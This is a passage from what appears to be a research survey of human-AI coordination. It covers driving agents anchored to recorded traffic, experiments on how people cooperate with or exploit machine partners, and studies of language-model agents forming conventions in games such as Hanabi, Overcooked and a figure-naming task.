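The at-fault rate leaves out the kind of collision that critics of overcautious cars have in mind. Subtracting one column of the results from another shows that collisions that were not the agent's fault occurred in 0.6% of scenes without an anchor and 1.3% with the 30-minute anchor. A slower car is more often in the way of recorded vehicles, which can't stop for it. Real drivers would brake in most of these cases, but the crash records of driverless cars show that some don't.

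Testing agents in replayed traffic also rewards them for fitting the replays. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some agents among recorded road users, who never respond to the agent, instead of by self-play. In replayed traffic, these agents had at-fault collisions in 0.2 to 0.3% of scenes, the best score in the test and better than any anchored agent. When they shared the road with copies of themselves, the rate was 0.8 to 1.2%.

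Nobody has yet shown that the benefit of an anchor carries over to real roads, and the simulated error rates are far too high for that. An at-fault collision in 0.6% of nine-second scenes means about one every 25 minutes of driving. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives human rates between one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco and one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres across the United States. The comparison is unfair to the agents, because the replays don't avoid them and the simulator counts every contact, but these effects would have to be enormous to explain the difference.

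Most of these agents also receive the exact position and speed of nearby road users from the simulator. *Pictura* (2026) notes that few if any sensors on a real car can supply this information. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) instead trains driving agents on simplified camera-like images. Companies are adopting the approach regardless. PlusAI (2026) says that its self-driving truck software practises difficult encounters by self-play, "anchored in real miles", and that a separate safety layer checks each planned movement for collisions. The company's product description doesn't measure what the anchor contributes.

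Even a good anchor can pass on human faults. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that such a penalty ties the agent to recorded behaviour when self-play could have found something better. This objection is too strong where the reward distinguishes good driving from bad. In recorded traffic, the 30-minute anchor alone reached its destination without an incident only 37% of the time, compared with 97% for the agent trained with it.

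The objection has more force where the reward doesn't distinguish between two behaviours. If rolling slowly through a stop sign at an empty junction earns the same reward in the simulator as halting completely, the agent will do whichever the recorded drivers did. Rolling through may be what the driver behind expects, but it is illegal. The same applies to habits that are right in one place and wrong in another, such as driving on the left. The agents in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* learned a new city from its map, which shows where the lanes are and which way they run, but not how long local drivers wait before they pull out.

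## How people behave when their partner is a machine

Anchor policies, human proxies and cloned practice partners mostly come from recordings of people dealing with other people. Developers who train an agent with them assume people will treat the agent the way they treat each other. Several experiments have tested this assumption by giving people machine partners, or partners they believed to be machines.

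### Scores and preferences in Hanabi

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 adults play Hanabi with two artificial partners. One, an Other-Play agent, had the best published cross-play scores at the time. The other, SmartBot, follows hand-written rules that include common human conventions. After a practice game, each person played three games with each agent without knowing which was which.

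Siu and colleagues expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to like it more, because its designers had built it for unfamiliar partners. Scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.709), but in a direct comparison people favoured SmartBot on seven of eight questions, including which agent they preferred, trusted and understood better. They were divided only on mental workload. Comments suggest that some people found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

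Some of the best players even preferred the agent they had scored worse with. The table gives their total scores over three games, out of 75.

| Participant | With Other-Play | With SmartBot | Preferred agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 68 | 54 | SmartBot |
| **6** | 57 | 28 | SmartBot, as strongly as the scale allowed |
| **19** | 68 | 48 | SmartBot, as strongly as the scale allowed |
| **20** | 70 | 35 | SmartBot, as strongly as the scale allowed |

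A Hanabi score depends on the shuffle and on both players, so it is a poor measure of the partner alone. People rated the team slightly higher when the score was higher (a correlation of about 0.28), but their ratings of the agent's own play were not significantly correlated with the score. Experience mattered more to the ratings. On several questions, the 19 people who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much lower than the ten novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard with a partner they can't predict. With so few people and such uneven shuffles, the trial could have missed a moderate difference in scores.

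*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger, later trial in which 241 people each played four games with each of two agents, drawn from a set of eight. People earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score, so they had a reason to value a partner that scored well. Yet excluding an agent that moved at random, the correlation between score and teamwork rating was only 0.20, so score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. An agent's average score with unrelated artificial agents did not correlate significantly with its rating.

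This time people rated Other-Play and SmartBot about equally, perhaps because the participants were less experienced. Most came from a general subject pool, and novices in the first trial had also rated the two similarly. Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings, so people don't dislike all learned agents. Preferences can also match scores, as in the Fictitious Co-Play trial, where people preferred the higher-scoring agent.

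The second trial also gave players a button to mark any move by their partner that seemed questionable. In 43% of the card plays they marked, the information available to the agent already showed that the card wouldn't fit. In 13% of the discards they marked, it showed that the discarded card was playable. Such discards are rare in games between agents, where every agent except the random one made them in at most 0.5% of moves.

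Siu and colleagues estimate that a one-percentage-point increase in these discards is associated with a 9-point drop on a 35-point teamwork scale. This estimate extrapolates beyond the data, because the seven non-random agents differed by only half a percentage point. With so few agents, some other difference between them could also explain the pattern.

People who rate an agent poorly can eventually affect the score if they change how they play. Siu and colleagues point out that agents trained on human games probably don't learn how a loss of trust changes a person's effort or strategy. Recordings of two committed people playing together will rarely show a player who has stopped giving hints because the partner ignores them.

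Neither trial included games between two people, so neither can directly show how the same person treats a human and a machine. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes an experiment that allows this comparison, in which 94 people each played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one.

### Exploiting a cooperative machine

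Hanabi players share one score, so nobody gains by letting a partner down. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) studied games in which people can gain that way. Across nine experiments, 1,975 participants each played a single game with an anonymous person or an artificial agent.

In the Trust game, the first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or hand the decision to the second player. The second player can then share, for 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Each point was worth two cents, so the second player earned 60 cents more by taking the 100 points than by sharing.

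The other games work as follows:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.
- **Chicken:** each player wants the other to give way, but the worst outcome for both is that neither does.
- **Stag Hunt:** both players do best by cooperating, but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing.
- **Reciprocity:** the second player can take a risk purely to be kind, and the first player then decides whether to repay it.

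| Share of people who cooperated | With a person | With an artificial agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust, first player** | 74% | 78% |
| **Trust, second player** | 75% | 34% |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 49% | 36% |
| **Chicken** | 69% | 56% |
| **Stag Hunt** | 86% | 80% |
| **Reciprocity, final decision** | 43% | 22% |

Mistrust does not explain the difference. In the Trust game, 83% of second players expected the artificial agent to cooperate, and 79% expected a person to. In the Reciprocity game, people who exploited a kind machine also felt significantly less guilty than those who exploited a kind person.

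In the Stag Hunt, players earn fewer points if they let down a cooperative partner, and the difference in how people treated machines and humans was not significant. People therefore seem to treat machines worse mainly when they gain by it, so the finding is more relevant to merging on a busy road than to a game such as Overcooked, where all players share the same payoff.

The Trust result is far too large to be due to chance. The evidence from the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken is weaker, because Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, and both results would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold in two-sided tests. When they repeated two of the games with new descriptions of the agent, people still exploited it in the Trust game, but the effect in Chicken was smaller.

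The effect also varies between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared people in the United States and Japan in two of these classic games. The Americans cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with humans, while the Japanese participants treated both alike.

How people treat a machine also depends on who receives its earnings. In an online experiment with 1,198 people, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, found that people reciprocated substantially more when they knew that a person would receive the machine's earnings. An empty robotaxi might therefore get less consideration from other drivers than one with a passenger. A vague beneficiary may not be enough, though, since people in one of Karpus and colleagues' repeat experiments still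 exploited an agent that earned money for an institution.

### Telling people that their partner is a bot

People might react to what a machine does or simply to knowing that it is a machine. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, separated the two by misinforming some participants about whether their partner was a human or a bot. The 698 participants each played at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same partner. Half played with a human and half with a bot, and about half of each group were told the truth about their partner.

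The bot used a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives an occasional lapse and punishes prolonged defection. People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the bot and 41% with another person. But those who believed their partner was a bot cooperated less throughout, even if the partner was actually a person. Disclosing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, enough to cancel the bot's advantage.

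In the first round, the label made no significant difference. The gap appeared in the second round, whether the partner had just cooperated or defected. The researchers told another 190 people that they were playing with a bot and that, according to the data, people do better if they treat a bot like a human. This advice had almost no effect.

The bot's own learning may have made matters worse. S++ keeps an "aspiration level", the payoff it expects per round. This starts at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. The level fell as the bot played with people, and fell further when they knew it was a bot. At a lower level, S++ is less likely to try for mutual cooperation. As both partners adapted, the bot was learning from treatment it received partly because of its label.

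Hiding that a partner is a machine would avoid the penalty, but Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues note that a machine can't ask a person for permission to pass as human without revealing what it is. People would instead have to consent to a general policy in advance.

### Pedestrians and drivers

Self-driving cars are usually easy to recognise, and they need to be cautious around people. In 2018 Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to argue that pedestrians will take priority over cars that are certain to yield.

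Suppose that stepping into the road saves a pedestrian a wait worth w, and that with probability q the car fails to stop and causes harm H. Stepping out is worthwhile roughly when w is greater than q × H. If avoiding the wait is worth 1 unit and an injury does a million units of harm, stepping out is worthwhile only if the chance of being hit is below one in a million. Few pedestrians can be that sure a human driver will stop. If the car always stops, q is 0 and stepping out is worthwhile however short the wait, so a steady stream of pedestrians could hold the car up indefinitely.

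The calculation assumes that pedestrians trust the car's sensors and care only about time and safety. Some would probably wait out of courtesy, just as a third of second players in the Trust game shared with a machine when they could have taken everything. A car that creeps forward at a crosswalk, as Waymo's began to do in 2025, also gives pedestrians some reason to wait.

Researchers can't isolate such reactions from crash records, but in an experiment they can control what people know about the cars. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 300 people drive small robot cars over the internet. Two drivers approached each other on a single-lane road, and a car that left the road to let the other pass lost 75% of its speed. Each pair played ten rounds, and each driver could earn up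 to $1.50 per round by arriving quickly.

This is a game of Chicken. In the payoff table, b is the most a driver can earn, c is the cost of swerving by hand, and c* is the cost of an automatic swerve.

| Your payoff | Other driver goes straight | Other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **You go straight** | 0, or b − c* with automatic steering | b |
| **You swerve** | b − c | b − c |

Drivers who take turns swerving earn b − c/2 per round on average, where b is the payoff before any swerving cost and c is the cost of a manual swerve. Automatic steering prevents a crash when both drivers go straight by making both cars swerve, at a cost of c* to each driver. If c* is no more than c, going straight is at least as good as swerving, whatever the other driver does. When both go straight, each earns b − c*. If c* equals c, each driver then bears the cost every round instead of every other round.

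Some cars also had automatic braking, which stopped the car once before a collision, but the driver controlled everything else. Half the pairs in the main experiment could send each other the messages "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

| Share of rounds | One driver gave way, no messages | Drivers took turns, no messages | Drivers took turns, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manual driving** | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
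| **Automatic braking** | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| **Automatic steering** | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |

Automatic steering reduced collisions, but it eliminated turn-taking. Letting people send messages didn't help, because those with automatic steering rarely sent any. When the researchers switched the automatic steering off after five rounds in a further test, its effect on reciprocity persisted. Each condition had only 15 pairs, so the percentages are uncertain.

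Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect of automatic steering in a follow-up with 240 participants, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, which compared real robot cars with virtual ones. Realistic surroundings encouraged people to communicate and reciprocate, but automatic steering discouraged them more strongly.

These experiments show that a machine can weaken a convention between people, so recordings of human drivers may become outdated as assistance systems spread, even for encounters between two human drivers. The experiments don't show how anyone treats a driverless car, because the drivers on both sides were people.

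### Machines that help people coordinate

Machines can also strengthen cooperation between people. In a 2017 experiment, Shirado and Christakis found that bots that behaved slightly randomly helped groups of people solve a task on a network. Shirado calls them "noisy bots" in *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI* (2025). A little randomness can free a group that is stuck, much as it frees two walkers who keep copying each other's last choice.

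In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) had 1,024 people in 64 networks play a public-goods game, in which people bear a cost to benefit others. Cooperation in such groups usually declines over time, but it rose from 60.4% to 79.4% when bots intervened in people's choice of partners. These bots changed who was connected to whom, so people had less opportunity to exploit them than in a game where the bot is the other player.

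A machine can also be a good partner if it can talk. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall et al., 2018) tested an algorithm called S# with people in five repeated games. S# could send *cheap talk*, messages that don't directly affect payoffs or bind the sender, and it established cooperative relationships with people.

S# did much worse with people when it couldn't send them messages. According to *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, it often fails to establish cooperation with people under those conditions, although it cooperates far more successfully with similar machines. Much of what S# needs to convey to people is evidently hard to infer from its moves alone.

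Talking may also offset the disadvantage a machine has when people know it is a machine. Karpus and colleagues cite an experiment in which a talking robot that did not hide that it was a robot cooperated more efficiently with people than people did with each other. However, people cooperated with the robot less often than with other humans.

These results come from very different kinds of partnership, and a reaction found in one may not occur in another. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 papers into five types of team and questioned whether findings carry over between them.

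### Training for reactions that the agent provokes

Let ρ₀ be how people behave with each other, and ρ(π) how they behave once they are used to an agent with policy π. Training with a fixed human model optimises J(π, ρ₀), but the agent's score when people actually use it is J(π, ρ(π)).

Suppose a developer is choosing how a self-driving car should merge. A car that waits loses 10 seconds whenever another driver cuts in front, while a car that edges forward loses 4 seconds in every merge. In recordings of human traffic, drivers cut in 20% of the time, so the developer expects waiting to lose 2 seconds on average and chooses it. Drivers then learn that these cars always wait and begin to cut in 80% of the time. This raises the average delay from waiting to 8 seconds, twice the delay from edging forward.

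The developer therefore has to collect new data after the cars are on the road. But a developer who simply refits the human model to the latest recordings may keep switching between waiting and edging forward. Edging forward looks better in the new data. If drivers respond to the more assertive cars by cutting in only 20% of the time again, waiting will look better in the next recordings, and the developer will switch back. To avoid this, the developer has to record which version of the car people were reacting to and judge each version by how it performs given the behaviour it produces. Each version also has to be in use long enough for people to get used to it.

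Developers can predict some reactions well enough to address them before deployment. Siu and colleagues' results suggest penalising moves that look like obvious mistakes to a person, even if they would help later. Developers can also test an agent under the label it will have in use, with people from the countries where it will operate.

An agent that keeps learning while people use it needs the same care, because it can adapt to their reluctance and prolong it, as S++ may have done.

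## Language-model agents as partners

Most of the agents described so far began training with no knowledge of people. An agent built on a large language model starts with a good deal of such knowledge, because developers train the model on human text, which covers traffic rules, manners and games, including guides to Hanabi. It might therefore choose what people would choose without practising with them. Developers then usually train the model further on people's ratings. But Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, point out that such ratings cover single responses, not how joint work goes over time.

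Background knowledge helps two partners coordinate only if it leads both to the same choice, which it does not do in some very simple games.

### Two natural meanings for one light

In November 2026, Hayler and colleagues reported tests of language-model agents on small coordination games. One was Cat and Dog, which also illustrates off-belief learning. In this game, a wall hides an animal from Bob. Alice can signal which animal it is with a light, without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall.

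A correct guess wins 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. If q is the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice meant it, the signal is worth

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10.

For strangers, q is ½ and the light signal is worth 0 points, while removing the wall always earns 5. The light is better only if Alice is more than 75% sure that Bob shares her code.

The agents were told that they would meet independent partners and should aim for a high score with them. In one failed game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini acknowledged in its written reasoning that neither code was better than the other, then matched the action (light on) with the first option (cat). In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 treated the light as an active warning, called "light on = dog" the natural convention, and never considered Bob's safe option of ending the game for half a point.

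Both readings are sensible. Human language gives agents many reasons to choose one code over another, and agents that settle on different reasons end up with different codes. The same thing happened when models wrote programs to play the game. Many programs paired "cat" with "on" because each came first in its list. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which pairs "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order can also lead to different codes, because in German the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*).

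Gemini always used the light to signal the cat, so it did well with copies of itself. GPT-5.2 was less consistent. As Alice, it removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only 5% when the instructions said its partner was an identical copy. Otherwise it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gives Bob no information.

More capable models were not reliably better. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the wall, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking kept turning on the light. Hayler and colleagues also tried three newer models at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model writes before it answers. Higher effort raised the rate of removing the wall from 0% to 74% for Claude Opus 5 and from 26% to 49% for Grok 4.5, but only from 6% to 11% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

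### Shared written principles

Hayler and colleagues propose a remedy called a *coordination-friendly definition*, a short set of written principles that independent developers could all give to their agents. In their hand-written version, they tell an agent to avoid any signalling code that an equivalent code could replace and any division of roles that the partners could swap.

The table shows how often two copies of the same model failed in nine games, with and without these principles. A failure is a score at or below the game's cut-off, such as 0 in Cat and Dog.

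| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast | Grok with principles | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cat and Dog** | 53% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| **Signalling over ten rounds** | 4% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| **Ten rounds, scrambled signals** | 8% | 4% | 14% | 2% |
| **Tiny Hanabi, one best code** | 23% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| **Tiny Hanabi, two equal codes** | 21% | 3% | 20% | 13% |
| **Brittle Bridge** | 14% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
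| **Narrow Tunnel** | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| **Matrix Game** | 34% | 3% | 22% | 16% |
| **Permuted Levers** | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The language-model agents often failed to coordinate even with copies of themselves, whereas agents trained by self-play rarely have this problem. Nobody had trained the language models on these games, so they had no private conventions to rely on.

The principles worked best in Cat and Dog. In a later test with four models, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, every pairing scored 5 in every game. Showing the models examples of good coordination from other games did not produce this result.

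In other games the principles made agents too cautious. In Brittle Bridge, two agents have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long, so one must go first. Grok's failures doubled because each copy waited for the other. In the ten-round signalling game, failures disappeared, but average scores fell from 96 and 83 to 50. The agents gave up points for the safe option in every round, a clear case of under-coordination.

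The principles can also remove a convention that works. In the version of Tiny Hanabi with two equal codes, a safe option guarantees 8 points and a shared code earns 10. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53 without the principles, because nearly all of them used the same arbitrary code, matching letters to numbers in order (A with 1 and C with 2). With the principles, the average fell to 7.10.

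Language-model agents did best when a clue's meaning was hard to dispute. In Hint-Guess, one player shows a card from their own hand to indicate the target card in their partner's hand. Agents that chose their moves directly scored about as well as people had in earlier research and used the same strategies, such as ruling out cards that a more obvious hint would have pointed to.

### Policies written and tested as code

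On 30 November 2026 Chirra and colleagues reported much better results with newer models. Their *coding agents* use a language model to write a policy as a program, as some of Hayler and colleagues' agents did, but they can also test and revise it:

1. The model receives the rules and the goal of scoring well with independently written partners. It has no access to the internet or the game's source code.
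2. It writes a program for both players, runs practice games in which the program plays with itself, and revises it for up to two hours.
3. It keeps the version it judges most likely to work with strangers.
4. The researchers pair programs from six separate runs, each of which began with differently worded instructions. The finished programs play without the language model.

The table shows average scores with partners from other runs in the OvercookedV2 kitchens, which require cooks to share information about recipes. The earlier methods include MEP and GAMMA, two population methods that Chirra and colleagues added to the comparison.

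| Kitchen | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grounded, simple** | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| **Grounded, ring** | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| **Test-time, simple** | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| **Test-time, wide** | 23 | 177 | 218 |
| **Demo, simple** | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| **Demo, wide** | 62 | 211 | 203 |

The improvement is largest in the test-time kitchens, where partners who haven't worked together before have to form a convention as they cook. The programs can signal their planned actions, detect when a partner departs from an established convention, and try another. Programs written by different models also worked well together.

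In Yokai, players look at face-down cards and move them to bring matching colours together. With nine cards and perfect memory, the best earlier method scored 4.8 with partners from other runs, while GPT-6 Astra scored 7.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.0. With imperfect memory, the earlier methods scored close to 0, while GPT-6 Astra scored 6.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 6.9. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in that version, though over only 25 games.

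The models might have seen these benchmarks in their training data. Both Claude models that Chirra and colleagues questioned could name all six kitchens. GPT-6 Astra could name none, but its programs still beat every earlier method. Coding agents also did well in two new kitchens. In one, ordinary self-play agents averaged 90 points with their training partners and 31 with others, while GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 74 and 66.

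### What changed between the two studies

Chirra and colleagues credit both the newer models and the chance to test and revise programs. To separate the two, they compared finished programs with ones written in a single attempt. In 25 of 30 comparisons, revision raised the average score that programs earned when paired with those from other runs. But even the programs GPT-6 Astra wrote in a single attempt beat the strongest earlier method in nine of ten games. The weaker GPT-5.6 Luna gained more from revision, which raised its Hanabi score from 7.0 to 13.2.

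The instructions may also have helped. They included a warning against "a private convention that succeeds only when both roles use this same policy", which is close to a coordination-friendly definition. The single attempts used the same instructions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the warning contributed.

GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in both studies, and its results depended heavily on the setting. In the simple grounded kitchen, a cook can give up 5 points to show the other cook the recipe, much as Alice can give up 5 points to remove the wall in Cat and Dog. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs averaged 129 points in the kitchen with partners from other runs, yet the model removed the wall at most 11% of the time. Besides the instructions, one possible reason is that showing the recipe takes a quarter of the 20 points earned for a correct dish, while removing the wall takes half the prize. The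 model also chose its moves directly in Cat and Dog instead of writing a program.

A more capable agent is not necessarily a better partner. In the six kitchens, Chirra and colleagues asked models of different strength either to score well with independent partners or to maximise their self-play score. Stronger models given the first goal wrote programs that worked better with independent partners. Stronger models given the second goal reached higher self-play scores, but they were also better at inventing private conventions, so their scores dropped more with partners from other runs.

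### Hanabi with human conventions

Hanabi allows a closer comparison with human habits. Chirra and colleagues paired each agent with two kinds of stand-in for people: bots that had learned from recorded human games, and the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows the basic level of the H-group conventions. Some coding agents received a written description of the same conventions. The table gives average scores.

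| Agent | With itself | With other runs | With bots trained on human games | With the convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary self-play** | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| **High-entropy self-play** | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| **Off-belief learning, level 4** | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| **Off-belief learning, level 6** | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 21.93 | 18.74 | 15.53 | 7.42 |
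| **GPT-5.6 Sol, given conventions** | 18.59 | 18.26 | 16.92 | 18.54 |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 20.00 | 19.35 | 18.60 | 12.38 |
| **Claude Opus 5, given conventions** | 20.05 | 19.09 | 17.75 | 18.21 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| **GPT-6 Astra, given conventions** | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1, given conventions** | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
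| **Hybrid with GPT-6 Astra** | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| **Hybrid with Claude Fable 5.1** | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

Claude Fable 5.1's programs play worse than the high-entropy agents, but they score about the same with bots trained on human games (19.34) as with programs from other runs (19.50). Even without the written conventions, they score nearly three times as much with the convention bot as the level 4 agents do.

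Knowledge from human text probably explains part of this. When Chirra and colleagues asked four models about the conventions, the models earned 83% to 89% of the available points, though they answered only 42% to 75% of worked examples correctly. The written description closed most of the remaining gap. Claude Fable 5.1, given the description, scored 20.25 with the convention bot, close to the 21.05 that two copies of the bot score together.

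A description of the conventions helps only a model that can turn it into a working program. When GPT-5.6 Luna was given the description, its score when paired with itself fell from 13.82 to 1.54.

Which agent is the better partner also depends on which of the two stand-ins for people it is tested with. Level 4 off-belief learning does slightly better than Claude Fable 5.1 with the bots trained on human games but nearly ten points worse with the convention bot. A developer who tested with only one stand-in could draw the wrong conclusion about which agent works better with the other.

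### The hybrid method

The programs score lower than neural networks in ordinary play, perhaps because it is hard to write code that keeps track of what a long series of hints implies. The hybrid method uses a program to choose the conventions and self-play to learn the rest. Training minimises

L(π) = L_SP(π) − λ × E[log π(a_code | h)],

where L_SP falls as the self-play score rises, h is what the agent has observed so far, and a_code is the move the program would make. E stands for the average over situations that the agent itself reaches, and λ is 0.2. The second term pushes the network to give the program's move a high probability.

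The program serves the same purpose as an anchor policy, but it comes from written rules instead of recorded games. Written rules are often easier to obtain, although people may not follow them exactly.

When paired with partners from other runs, the hybrid agents score nearly as well as the best neural networks. When paired with either stand-in for people, they score higher than every other agent in the table. A hybrid agent and the convention bot score higher together than two copies of the bot, because the hybrid follows the bot's conventions and otherwise plays better. The hybrids' advantage over the programs alone disappears in larger games. With five players, the hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra scored 20.03 with the convention bot, compared with 20.91 for GPT-6 Astra's own programs.

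The study had no live human partners. Chirra and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real-world settings.

### Teams made of different models

Language-model agents may also have to work with other companies' models. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a survival game called ALEM to test this. Three agents explore, gather materials, build and fight. Some achievements require several agents to act at the same time, or one agent to finish what another started.

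A model can be good at the game and still coordinate badly. On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the available reward for ordinary tasks, second to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 13.8%, but only 4.2% of the reward for coordination. Gemini earned 17.5% of the coordination reward when the agents could send messages and 5.3% when they were not allowed to.

Tessera and colleagues then formed six mixed teams. They compared each team's score with the average score of its three models when each played with two copies of itself. All six scored lower on coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average, but they scored 1.1 points higher on ordinary tasks.

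Tessera and colleagues suggest that mixed teams may have trouble aligning their conventions and plans. But uneven skill could also make mixed teams do worse, on average, than teams made up of copies of a single agent. Suppose a task needs all three agents, and they do their parts successfully with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. A mixed team succeeds with probability p₁p₂p₃. The average for teams of copies is (p₁³ + p₂³ + p₃³)/3, which is never smaller. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, the mixed team succeeds 22.5% of the time and the teams of copies 32.6% on average.

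Mixed teams do better, however, on tasks that any one agent can complete, because the team benefits from its best member. With the same numbers, the mixed team succeeds 97.5% of the time and the teams of copies 91.6%. ALEM counts an achievement if any agent unlocks it, so mixed teams should do better on ordinary tasks. The result therefore does not show that the models had conflicting habits, and Tessera and colleagues treat six teams as initial evidence.

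### Trials with live people

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test with people. Two partners see the same ten abstract figures made of geometric shapes. One describes a figure, the other picks it out, and they swap roles each turn. Each figure comes up five times, so partners can develop shared names. The 109 participants did not know whether their partner was a human or GPT-5.

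| | Two people | Two copies of GPT-5 | A person and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct choices, first time through** | 81% | 56% | 54% |
| **Correct choices, fifth time through** | 93% | 99% | 70% |
| **Words per description, fifth time through** | 6 | 56 | about 30 |

Pairs of people and pairs of GPT-5 copies both learned to coordinate almost perfectly, while pairs of one person and GPT-5 fell far behind. Two copies of GPT-5 ended at 99%, so the gap was not due to GPT-5 being unable to tell the figures apart. People mostly compared a figure to something familiar, such as an ice skater. Two copies of GPT-5 gave long geometric descriptions and repeated much of the same wording each time. When GPT-5 described a figure to a person, it was no more likely to reuse a description that had worked than one that had failed.

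In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether the problem was only one of style. They instructed GPT-5 to use short comparisons and shorten them as the game went on. It then wrote messages about as short as people's, and 59% of its partners believed it was human, up from 12% with the original instructions. Accuracy improved slightly but stayed well below that of human pairs. The researchers conclude that partners also need similar ways of interpreting descriptions. Both experiments used GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, so newer models may do better.

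In this game, GPT-5's knowledge of human language helped it partly understand its human partners, but it could not settle on names with them as quickly as another person would. Its failure also differs from that of self-trained agents, because it had not practised this game with copies of itself. Two copies were good partners simply because they described things in similar ways.

In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) tested teamwork on a task in which a person and a robot arm build one structure out of coloured pieces. Each sees only a flat picture of how the structure should look from their own side. The robot used either a language-model planner or a policy trained by self-play. One version of the planner also estimated which picture the person had.

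All five participants finished the structure with both versions of the planner. Only one finished with the self-play policy, and the other four gave up in frustration. The average score on a trust questionnaire was 68.6 before the experiment, 84.9 after working with the full planner, and 57.1 after working with the self-play policy.

In simulations without people, the ranking of the methods was reversed. A pair of self-play policies finished all ten attempts, in five steps on average, while a pair of language-model planners finished six. A planner paired with a self-play policy never finished.

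The argument about machine-only practice predicts this reversal, but five graduate students are too few to establish how large the effect is. The language-model robot also had the advantage that it could discuss the plan aloud with the person, while the self-play policy received no information about what the person said. Better communication may therefore explain as much of the difference as better conventions do.

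### Language models in place of customers

Developers often test language-model agents with other language models that play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checked this practice on 165 customer-service tasks by comparing 451 people playing customers with 31 simulated customers, using the same service agent for both.

The simulated customers were too easy to work with, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. They tended to give all the necessary information at once, and when the agent made a mistake they changed course without complaining. On a 100-point scale of similarity to human customers, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically.

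The error can go in either direction. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. They substituted least well for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Developers therefore can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed amount.

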